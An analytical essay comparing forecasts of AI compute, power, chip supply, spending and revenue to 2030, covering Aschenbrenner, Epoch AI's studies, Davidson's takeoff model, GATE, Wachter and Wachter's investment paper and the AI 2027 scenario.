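Overall demand for electricity is growing about as Aschenbrenner expected. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) forecasts that American demand will rise about 25 percent in five years after two flat decades, though electric vehicles and heat pumps account for part of that. Forecasts of demand from AI alone are far below his. The Canon Institute for Global Studies (2026) reviewed dozens of industry and technical reports and concluded that AI-related demand will require 75 to 100 GW of new generating capacity in total by 2030, as much as Aschenbrenner's largest cluster would use by itself.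 Powell argues in *The 100 GW Mirage* that even a US government ambition to add 100 GW of dependable capacity borders on fantasy, mainly because permits and construction take so long.

The power estimate is also the easiest part of the forecast to change without affecting the rest. Aschenbrenner assumes 1 kW per H100e through 2030 and expects only limited gains in efficiency. If chips became 40 percent more efficient each year, as Epoch AI assumes in its estimate for a national project, 100 million H100e would need about 19 GW in 2030. A developer could then reach the compute he projects, and any capabilities that come with it, with a fifth of the electricity. He expected developers to use any breakthrough in efficiency to buy more compute rather than to save power.

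### American soil, secrecy and "The Project"

Aschenbrenner wants the largest clusters built in the United States or close democratic allies, because whoever controls a data center could seize it or copy the finished model. He accepts chip factories abroad, which he compares to foreign uranium deposits, but he compares building an AGI data center abroad to storing the finished bombs there. Gulf states were offering developers money and electricity. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. It calls the lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting and political opposition increasingly limit construction.

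Theft could waste the investment even if every cluster were American. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that a rival who copied a trained model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, would match trillions of dollars of spending at almost no cost. He thinks stolen research methods matter sooner. Algorithms improving about threefold a year for several years could be worth a cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and he expected the key methods to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He wanted data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, staff with security clearances, and research in secure government-style facilities. He thinks only a government could provide all this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a later effort with a similar aim, in which more than 50 participants from AI labs,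 government and industry are drawing up a technical roadmap.

In *The Project* he predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading labs would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He does not expect outright nationalization. A joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the government could work with the Defense Department much as Boeing does. Besides security, he gives three reasons:

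- No chief executive should have sole command of what may be a decisive weapon.
- Competing labs will cut corners on safety.
- The United States will need a lead over China, which he thinks could build a 100 GW cluster more easily, and some of that lead would buy time for safety work.

Aschenbrenner presents the government project mainly as a prediction. He compares it to early 2020, when Congress ignored Covid for weeks and then appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. His spending projections support this prediction less than his confidence suggests. They can explain why the government would take an interest, but his argument for a takeover rests on the military importance of superintelligence, and he thinks companies will raise the money for the clusters themselves until about 2030.

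### What a national project could build

Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 how large a training run such a project could achieve. They defined it as a government program that pools private companies' chips and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. Apollo's 0.8 percent comes to $244 billion a year. They assumed three years of this spending, with 80 percent going to hardware, and 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each dollar, improving 30 percent a year. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent utilization, and uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed:

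- 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Berg and Ho then extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave 27 million H100 equivalents. With the same run length, utilization and arithmetic, those chips would perform just under 2 × 10^29 FLOP. They put this second estimate at 3 × 10^29 but chose 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027 as their headline figure. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Much of the gain comes from pooling the chips. They estimate that pooling, without any additional building, would multiply the compute of the largest project four to five times and bring progress forward by about a year.

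They examined power more closely than any other constraint. They calculated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. Companies already planned to open 8.8 GW of new gas plants in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first, to speed up construction or take power from existing plants. They concluded that chips would limit the project before electricity did.

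That conclusion depends on Berg and Ho multiplying the chips' power draw by 0.4 because the chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed. This step is doubtful because a chip waiting for data still uses much of its normal power. Without the reduction, the cluster would need 18.5 GW, about twice the capacity of the new gas plants. Spreading the run over several sites would make that power easier to supply.

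Berg and Ho acknowledge other obstacles. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project but also cut off its chips, and developers would need time for intermediate runs before attempting one 500 times larger than any previous run. They also stress that the project might never happen.

Private AI capex in 2026 is running above the $732 billion that Berg and Ho assumed a government project would spend over three years. If three-quarters of the world's compute stock is still in the United States and the stock has kept growing at its recent pace, American data centers passed 27 million H100e during 2026. Those chips have not been pooled, and only a government is likely to pool them.

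The idea of a government AGI project has had official support. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project-style program for AGI its top recommendation, and the Department of Energy has repeatedly compared AI with the Manhattan Project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes Stargate, a data center project centered in Texas with commitments of roughly $100 billion a year, as a step toward such a program. Researchers have also studied what a project would require. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centers depend on Chinese-made components that spies could compromise. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes mandatory reports when compute passes set thresholds, and rules that let either technical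 staff or leaders halt development.

The government has so far taken a looser approach. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and the companies keep their own chips and models.

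## Epoch AI's estimates of what can physically be built by 2030

Berg and Ho thought that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, compared with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Private developers would reach that size around 2030 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) examined whether a run that large would be physically possible by 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow: electric power, chip production, training data and the "latency wall", a minimum training time that more chips cannot shorten. Each estimate was a range with an 80 percent chance of containing the true value.

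| Limit | Supply available in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for one lab's training | 20 to 400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency wall | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

### Power and chips

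Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with a peak demand of 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, runs to last three times as long, and developers to switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the work done per watt. Together these changes cut the power needed 24-fold, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW.

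American data centers had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024. Utilities and analysts projected growth of roughly 15 percent a year, which would bring capacity to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of the AI capacity and used 80 percent of its share for one training run, the run would have 8 GW. No single campus was likely to supply that much, so the company would have to split the run between sites. Epoch AI calculated that fiber links between the sites could carry the necessary data.

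The run would occupy about 16 million H100e for six months. Epoch AI expected packaging, which joins processors to memory, and memory production to limit chip supply. TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024, from about 15,000 silicon wafers a month. Epoch AI assumed that chip output would grow 30 to 100 percent a year and that each new chip would be faster. After it allowed for competing labs and for chips that serve customers, its median estimate was 100 million H100e for one lab's training, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Wafers were plentiful, because the two million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5 percent of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip.

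### Data and the latency wall

The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model should see 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token per parameter. The whole web would therefore suit a model with 25 trillion parameters:

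- 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP

That falls short of the 2030 run. Images and video might triple the data, which would allow a run about ten times larger because compute rises with the square of the data. The range for data is the widest of the four, partly because nobody knows how many text tokens an image is equivalent to (the researchers used values from 2 to 290). They left out synthetic data, which AI models generate, although they thought it would probably help. They roughly estimated that generating it would take as much compute as the training itself.

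The latency wall exists because a model trains on one batch of data at a time, and each batch must pass through the model's layers in order. Chips must exchange results at every layer, which takes at least about 120 microseconds per batch. A model with 700 trillion parameters would have roughly 900 layers, so each batch would take at least 0.11 seconds. At 60 million tokens per batch, the training data would fill about 230 million batches and take about 290 days to process, however many chips the developer owns. That is close to the longest run Epoch AI considered practical, and the model would use about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the projected run for 2030.

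### Possible and paid for

Power and chips are the tightest of the four limits. With all four combined, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely to be possible. Its cost estimate assumes a three-month run on 30 million H100e. At the assumed rates of improvement, an H100e would cost about $6,000 by 2030, so the chips would cost roughly $200 billion in total. If developers also had to pay for the power supply, it would add about 40 percent to the cost of the chips.

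Epoch AI did not try to predict whether anyone would spend this much. It mentioned evidence that might persuade investors, such as a model like GPT-5 earning more than $20 billion within a year of release. OpenAI's revenue appears to have passed that mark. The Business Times, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026), reported a run rate of more than $40 billion a year, though that covers all of OpenAI's products.

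Physical and financial limits are hard to separate. TSMC builds packaging lines when it expects customers to order chips, and utilities plan for the data centers that developers propose. Epoch AI took its supply figures largely from such plans, so they already reflect the spending that suppliers expected in 2024. It partly accounted for this by assuming that growth in power supply and chip output would tend to be high or low together. Higher spending would therefore raise the physical limits, but only after a delay, which Epoch AI estimated at three to five years for a large expansion of power supply.

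### The limit on training duration

The $200 billion estimate would halve if the run lasted six months instead of three, because each chip would do twice the work. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year, which has supplied a third of the growth in training compute. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

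The limit comes from the cost of not waiting. A developer who starts a run commits to the methods and chips available at the time. If algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, the same money buys about four times as much effective compute a year later, so a rival who starts later can overtake a very long run. Suppose a run must finish by a fixed date. Each extra month of training adds compute, but it also means starting with older technology:

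- effective compute ∝ T × (3 × 1.35)^(−T), where T is the length of the run in years

This is largest when T = 1 / ln(4.05), or 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median.

Once training runs stop getting longer, developers need more hardware to stay on trend. If training compute grows fourfold a year and runs lengthen 1.4-fold, the cluster's computing power has to grow only 2.9-fold. With price-performance improving 1.4-fold, developers can do this by doubling cluster spending each year. Without longer runs, they must almost triple it. If they keep doubling it, training compute grows 2.9-fold a year, and after three years the largest run is 2.7 times smaller than the trend implies.

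Developers may already face this choice, since frontier runs seem to have settled at around two months. Under the formula, runs that short would make sense only if technology improved about 400-fold a year, so developers probably have other reasons for them, such as pressure to release new models quickly. A two-month run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need 45 million H100e, costing about $300 billion. It would also need far more power than the study's estimate of 6 GW, which assumed runs three times as long as Llama's 72 days. Without that increase, the figure is about 17 GW, twice what Epoch AI expected the largest company to have. Short runs therefore weaken the study's conclusion considerably unless power supply grows faster than the study assumed.

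### Power and chip supply since 2024

Power supply for AI has probably grown faster so far than Epoch AI's central estimate, which has American AI data centers growing about 47 percent a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. By then, about 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide. If three-quarters of them were in the United States and each needed 0.7 to 1.7 kW, they required 8 to 20 GW. Colossus 2, at nearly 1 GW, has also reached the low end of Epoch AI's 2030 range for a single campus about four years early.

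The next few years look harder. Epoch AI relied on gas plants being built in less than two years, but the turbine shortage has since undermined that assumption. Epoch AI had already warned that new transmission lines typically take about ten years and that new power plants had recently waited five years for a grid connection.

Chip production has more room to slow down. For one lab to train on 100 million H100e with the 26 percent share that Epoch AI assumed, the world's stock would have to reach about 385 million by 2030. The stock was 20 million at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow 2.1 times a year, and it has been growing 3.3 times a year. In May 2026, however, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

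### The spending and revenue in *AI in 2030*

Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest model of 2030 will use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the leading models of 2025, and will be trained on a cluster costing about $200 billion. It expects such training runs to need about 10 GW of power.

If the developer writes the cluster off over four years, the hardware costs $50 billion a year. Epoch AI expects labs to use about as much compute for serving customers as for training, so a lab would need about $100 billion of revenue a year to cover its compute, before paying staff. Revenue at the leading labs had been doubling or tripling each year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Growth has since kept up with that projection, and Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion is already about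 two-thirds of the $100 billion.

Epoch AI used a simple economic model to judge whether customers would gain enough to pay such sums. About a third of American work tasks can be done remotely. Doubling output in a tenth of those tasks would raise GDP by 1 to 2 percent, and doubling it in half of them would raise GDP by 6 to 10 percent. The model does not show how soon this would happen, and the delay could be long. Investment in information technology reached hundreds of billions of dollars in 1999, but online sales took about a decade to reach a similar level.

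Epoch AI gives several credible reasons why growth might depart from the trend. Investors could lose confidence, governments could regulate tightly, or chips or energy could run short. Automated AI research could instead push progress above the trend. Epoch AI regards continued investment as the largest uncertainty for training compute.

### The capabilities it extrapolated

*AI in 2030* covers four fields of research.

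| Field | Tests | Expected by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | SWE-bench (fixing reported bugs) solved in 2026, RE-Bench (research engineering tasks of about eight hours) in 2027 | AI writes complex scientific software from a plain description |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath (problems up to expert level) solved as early as 2027 | AI helps turn proof sketches into formal proofs |
| Molecular biology | PoseBusters (how small molecules bind to proteins) solved within a few years, questions about laboratory protocols by 2030 | AI assists with desk research |
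| Weather | AI already 10 to 30 percent better than traditional methods on key variables | Better forecasts of rare events |

Epoch AI predicted when the tests would be solved by fitting an S-shaped curve to the best score achieved so far at each point in time. The fit does not include compute, so Epoch AI's spending projections give a reason to expect the curves to continue but do not determine the dates. A reader who expects spending to fall short therefore cannot calculate how much later a test would be solved.

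The mathematics forecast was slightly too cautious. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI had corrected the test in June, after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. It had also considered it plausible that AI would prove substantial new results on its own before 2030. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

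SWE-bench became unreliable before any model had clearly solved it. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 problems from the 500-problem version whose scores Epoch AI extrapolated. At least 59 percent of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training. On those figures, a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84 percent.

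Epoch AI was less certain about open-ended work, which people might still have to supervise closely. The evidence so far supports that caution. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Spending on frontier models matters much less for the forecasts in biology and weather. GenCast, a leading weather model, trained on 32 of Google's chips for five days, and Epoch AI expects further gains to depend mainly on collecting better data. In biology, researchers still need laboratory experiments. Drug trials and approval take about eight years, so even much higher AI spending would hardly change which drugs regulators approve in 2030.

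## Models that calculate the spending instead of assuming it

Epoch AI's projections for 2030 assume that spending stays on trend regardless of what the resulting models earn. Real companies adjust their spending to their earnings. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year by early 2026, up 123 percent in twelve months, and its quarterly capex had risen 84 percent, according to company filings that Wachter and Wachter (2026) collected in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Better AI earns more, which persuades managers and lenders to pay for more compute, which improves AI further. A disappointing model can therefore reduce later spending and slow the development of its successors.

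### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He kept Cotra's multiplication of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency but let each factor respond to progress in AI. In simplified form:

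- E = I × H × S
- f rises with the logarithm of E
- I grows slowly while f is small, then faster, up to a ceiling
- H and S grow faster as research spending rises and as AI does more of the research

Here E is the effective compute of the largest training run, I the spending on it, H price-performance, S algorithmic efficiency and f the share of tasks AI can do. Spending speeds up at what Davidson calls "wake-up", when AI does enough valuable work for investors to see what it could become. The model's investors follow a rule instead of calculating a return, and that rule can speed spending up but cannot represent a loss of confidence.

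The length of the takeoff depends on the "FLOP gap", the ratio of the effective compute needed for full automation to the amount at which AI starts to matter economically. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is a factor of 10,000 and that each year chips improve 1.5-fold and algorithms threefold, the rates Genewein and colleagues use. The time to cross the gap then depends on spending growth as follows.

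| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5× | 6.1 years |
| 1.4× | 6.3× | 5.0 years |
| 2.5× | 11.3× | 3.8 years |
| 5× | 22.5× | 3.0 years |

Raising the growth factor of spending from its recent 2.5 to 5 shortens the timeline by about ten months, while halting spending growth lengthens it by more than two years. According to Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicts that going from 20 to 100 percent will take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. In Davidson's model, AI's contribution to research provides part of the acceleration, so spending would not have to grow fivefold.

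Wake-up comes too late to affect when AI first becomes economically important. That date depends on the growth rates Davidson assumed for the period before wake-up, and when Crox updated those rates, the forecast moved about five years earlier.

### GATE's optimizing planner

Epoch AI programmed Davidson's model, then replaced its investment rule with a calculation in *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Each year, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner foresees the results of every choice and picks the path that maximizes the value of households' consumption over time, counting later consumption for less.

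The first step converts investment into compute. The stock Q changes each year by:

- ΔQ = purchases × H − 0.3 × Q

About 30 percent of the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Better software makes the whole stock more useful, while better chips help only new purchases. Rapid buying also costs extra because suppliers cannot expand quickly. For purchases x, measured as a fraction of the existing stock, the simplest version of GATE's formula multiplies the normal price by:

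- ((1 + x)^χ − 1) / (χx)

Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2. With χ = 3, a planner who buys as much compute in a year as the world already has pays 2.3 times the normal price per chip, and one who buys three times as much pays seven times the normal price.

The planner then divides the compute between training and use. Larger training runs increase the share of tasks AI can do, which rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. With a FLOP gap of 10,000, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates a quarter of the tasks that AI could not do at the start. Within limits, a model can also do harder tasks by using 10 to 100 times more compute while working, which substitutes for a roughly tenfold larger training run. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". The number of digital workers on each task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed for one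 worker's output.

Finally, human and digital workers produce output together. GATE treats tasks as complements, so the work AI cannot do holds back the economy, but partial automation can still have a large effect. Suppose AI does 30 percent of tasks with practically unlimited digital workers, and the people who did those tasks move to the other 70 percent. With GATE's default setting, the economy's total labor input rises 2.5-fold. If the displaced workers find no other work, it rises 1.7-fold. If AI does half of all tasks and all displaced workers move to the other half, it rises 5.8-fold.

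This helps explain why growth in the default simulation can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) call the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

### The $25 trillion optimum

Potlogea and Ho report that the best AI investment for 2025 in these simulations was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output, compared with the 1 percent or so actually spent in 2026. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all work would capture much of that value. If it captured all of it, bringing full automation forward by about six months would justify spending $25 trillion.

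Epoch AI called spending on this scale unrealistic when it released the model, and advised readers to treat the results as a qualitative description. In a later essay on why compute growth may slow, it called the $25 trillion figure dubious, mainly because investors do not know what larger models will earn. Hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data center cost nearly $10 billion. A cluster a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and its owners would learn whether it was profitable only after spending the money. Investors therefore have good reason to scale up about tenfold at a time and check the returns before going further. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

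GATE also includes adjustment costs, which make building quickly more expensive, but it does not explicitly model the years it takes to build a chip factory or power plant.

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the result more realistic. They assumed that AI developers capture only a tenth of the benefit of their research, which barely changed first-year investment. When they also made investors uncertain about how far automation could go, investment fell from 24 to about 15 percent of world output.

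These changes are milder than they look. The first applies only to research, so the planner still counts the full benefit of every chip, including the large share that would go to customers in a real market. In the second, investors put equal odds on automation stopping at 30 percent of tasks and reaching 100 percent. Even the pessimistic case therefore includes the 2.5-fold increase in labor calculated above, and investors don't consider the possibility that AI will automate only a few percent of work.

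Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world is probably investing too little in AI, although they cannot say why the gap is so large. They mention possible regulation, taxes on AI profits and the cost of robots for physical work, and they accept that they may have missed flaws in the model that investors see. A gap this large is at least as good a reason to doubt the model as to doubt the investors. GATE shows why spending could run far ahead of revenue, but its spending figures are too unrealistic to use in a forecast of training compute.

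### Working backwards from actual spending

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 instead took the spending as given and asked what investors must believe for it to make sense. Their working paper, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in June 2026, covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

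| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the five companies ($ billion) | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The figures for 2026 are mostly the companies' own forecasts. No company had given official guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's figures from signed contracts, leases and revenue targets.

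They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's output is:

- Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

K is the sector's capital, mainly data centers and chips, and z is its productivity. Companies buy capital until the last dollar earns just 40 cents a year, enough to cover 25 cents for replacing worn-out or obsolete equipment and the 15 cents investors require as a return. Under these assumptions, the amount of capital companies want is proportional to z. A "rare boom" is a sudden jump in z, which leaves companies with too little capital for their new productivity, so they spend heavily to catch up.

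In 2022, before the boom, the companies were spending just enough to replace what wore out, so their capital was 155 / 0.25, or $620 billion. If the boom multiplies productivity by B, they must first raise their capital from $620 billion to B times that amount. They must also replace a quarter of the old stock in 2024 and a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, so:

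- 2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + B − 1 + 0.75B)
- B = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

If the boom were smaller, the investments would lose money. The factor of 2.7 measures the value of what the AI sector produces, not how capable AI will become or when. The sector made up about 3 percent of the economy, so the factor on its own adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. That is still far more than the 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated from which tasks AI can do.

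The result depends considerably on the assumptions. In the table below, the value 2.2 is Wachter and Wachter's own alternative, and the other changes apply their formulas to different inputs.

| Assumption | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7 |
| Spending in 2027 stays at the 2026 level | 2.4 |
| Equipment loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% | 2.2 |
| While investing, companies already saw a 50% chance of another equal boom the next year | 1.9 |
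| Capital builds up year by year as the money is spent | 3.5 |
| Half of 2022 spending, and the same sum each later year, had nothing to do with AI | 4.4 |

The factor of 1.9 matters most for interpreting the paper, because companies may be spending partly in the hope of a future breakthrough. A large gain already achieved can justify the same data centers as a smaller gain with a good chance of another. Wachter and Wachter assume that nobody expected further booms before 2028, and acknowledge that earlier expectations would lower their estimate.

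### Scenarios to 2030

Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another boom as large as the first in each of 2029 and 2030, which is the most uncertain assumption they could make. They defend it by citing the wide spread of expert forecasts for human-level AI rather than deriving it from the spending data.

| Further booms | Probability | AI sector's share of GDP | GDP added by AI | Data center capacity |
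|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 8% | 5% | 141 GW |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 19% | 20% | 380 GW |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 39% | 58% | 1,020 GW |

The capacity figures assume that a gigawatt costs $12.5 billion. Another cited estimate is as high as $40 billion, which would cut the capacity by more than two-thirds.

Wachter and Wachter compare these scenarios with forecasts from industry leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" arriving around 2028. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year, which would take three further booms. Elon Musk expects the economy to double in five or six years. Both forecasts exceed the paper's most extreme scenario, and Wachter and Wachter take them as a sign that their estimates are conservative. But the five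 companies are spending much less than these forecasts would justify, so the companies' managers either do not fully believe them or do not expect to collect most of the gains.

The estimated 4 percent annual chance of a boom after 2030 comes from the price of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Subtracting the dividend yield of about 1 percent from an assumed return of 8 percent gives expected dividend growth of 7 percent. This is the weakest step, because it treats the expected growth of the whole stock market as the growth of the AI sector. It also ignores share buybacks, through which companies return much of their cash to shareholders.

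### Whether spending reveals beliefs

The reverse calculation works only if the companies are well informed and invest for the returns on AI itself. They have better information than outsiders. By early 2026 customers had signed contracts for $627 billion of future revenue at Microsoft, $553 billion at Oracle and $460 billion at Google's cloud business. However, a few AI labs account for much of the demand. OpenAI has committed to use about 2 GW of Amazon's AI chips and Anthropic up to 5 GW, and Wachter and Wachter describe OpenAI as the largest single source of demand for AI compute. The five companies' budgets therefore depend partly on whether the same labs can keep raising money and finding customers, so they are not independent judgments.

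Well-informed companies can also overspend as a group. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that competitors in a winner-take-all research race invest more in total than the prize justifies. Suppose five companies compete for a prize worth $1 trillion and each believes it has a 40 percent chance of winning. Each would spend up to $400 billion. If they all spent that much, an observer who inferred the prize's value from their $2 trillion total would think it was twice as large as it is.

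Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied factors are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the expected gain is large even for individual companies. But Oracle's managers probably don't expect three times as much improvement in AI as Amazon's managers do. They more likely expect to win a larger share of the market, and the calculation cannot separate that expectation from confidence in the technology.

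Defensive spending causes a similar problem. A company that earns $100 billion a year might see a 30 percent chance that a rival's AI will take half of it. It would then pay up to $15 billion a year to remove the threat, even if AI added nothing to the industry's total sales. Under Wachter and Wachter's method, that spending would count as a sign of expected productivity growth.

Other motives shift the estimate in the opposite direction. Cautious managers may invest less than the technology justifies, and companies protecting a monopoly may limit capacity to keep prices high. Wachter and Wachter also accept that the buildout may be a bubble, like the buildout of fiber-optic networks in the late 1990s.

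Revenue will eventually be a better test than spending. With a factor of 2.7, the companies would own about $1,050 billion more AI capital than before the boom. At 40 cents a year for each dollar, that capital must earn about $420 billion a year after staff, electricity and other running costs. By summer 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualized revenue of a little over $100 billion, before subtracting those costs. Other AI products add to that, but the spending makes sense only if AI revenue keeps growing quickly for several more years.

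## AI 2027: spending, revenue and automated research

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organization. A fictional American lab called OpenBrain sells its models to pay for more compute, then uses them to do AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he considered 2027 the most likely single year for such a takeoff, although his median estimate had already moved to 2028. The scenario's figures for chips, budgets and revenue come from Romeo Dean's compute forecast.

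### From chip factories to OpenBrain's budget

Dean bases his compute forecast on chip production rather than spending. He expects the total area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold a year and performance per unit of area to grow 1.35-fold a year. He therefore projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

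The rate of 1.35 is Epoch AI's historical trend, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. Nvidia's Rubin chip should run six times as fast as an H100 on about 2.4 times as much silicon, a 2.5-fold gain per unit of silicon in three years. TSMC had announced that it would expand advanced packaging 1.6-fold a year. Dean expected packaging capacity to double each year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. He treated memory the same way.

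| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced (H100e) | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Cost of owning one H100e | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| World AI data center spending | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Leading lab's compute cost | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Leading lab's revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |

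The dollar totals in this forecast follow from the number of chips, so a larger budget would buy little extra compute unless TSMC and the memory makers also expanded faster. For 2027, 60 million H100e at $15,000 each comes to $900 billion, close to Dean's $1 trillion. The same calculation for 2025 gives only $275 billion, so his $400 billion must include something else.

Dean uses OpenAI as his example of the leading lab and projects that its share of the world's compute will rise from 5 percent at the end of 2024 to 20 percent three years later. He extrapolates its revenue from $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024, and compares the result with a study by the forecasting company FutureSearch, which found that the fastest-growing companies have taken less and less time to get from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. Making that jump in four years would set a record but fit the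 trend. On these figures, the lab's revenue overtakes its compute cost in 2026.

### Compute moves from training to research

Until early 2027, OpenBrain uses more compute for training than for anything else. Its largest run ends in March 2027 at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times the compute of GPT-4. After that, the lab keeps improving its existing model instead of training a larger one from scratch, and moves its compute to research.

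| Use of the lab's compute | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
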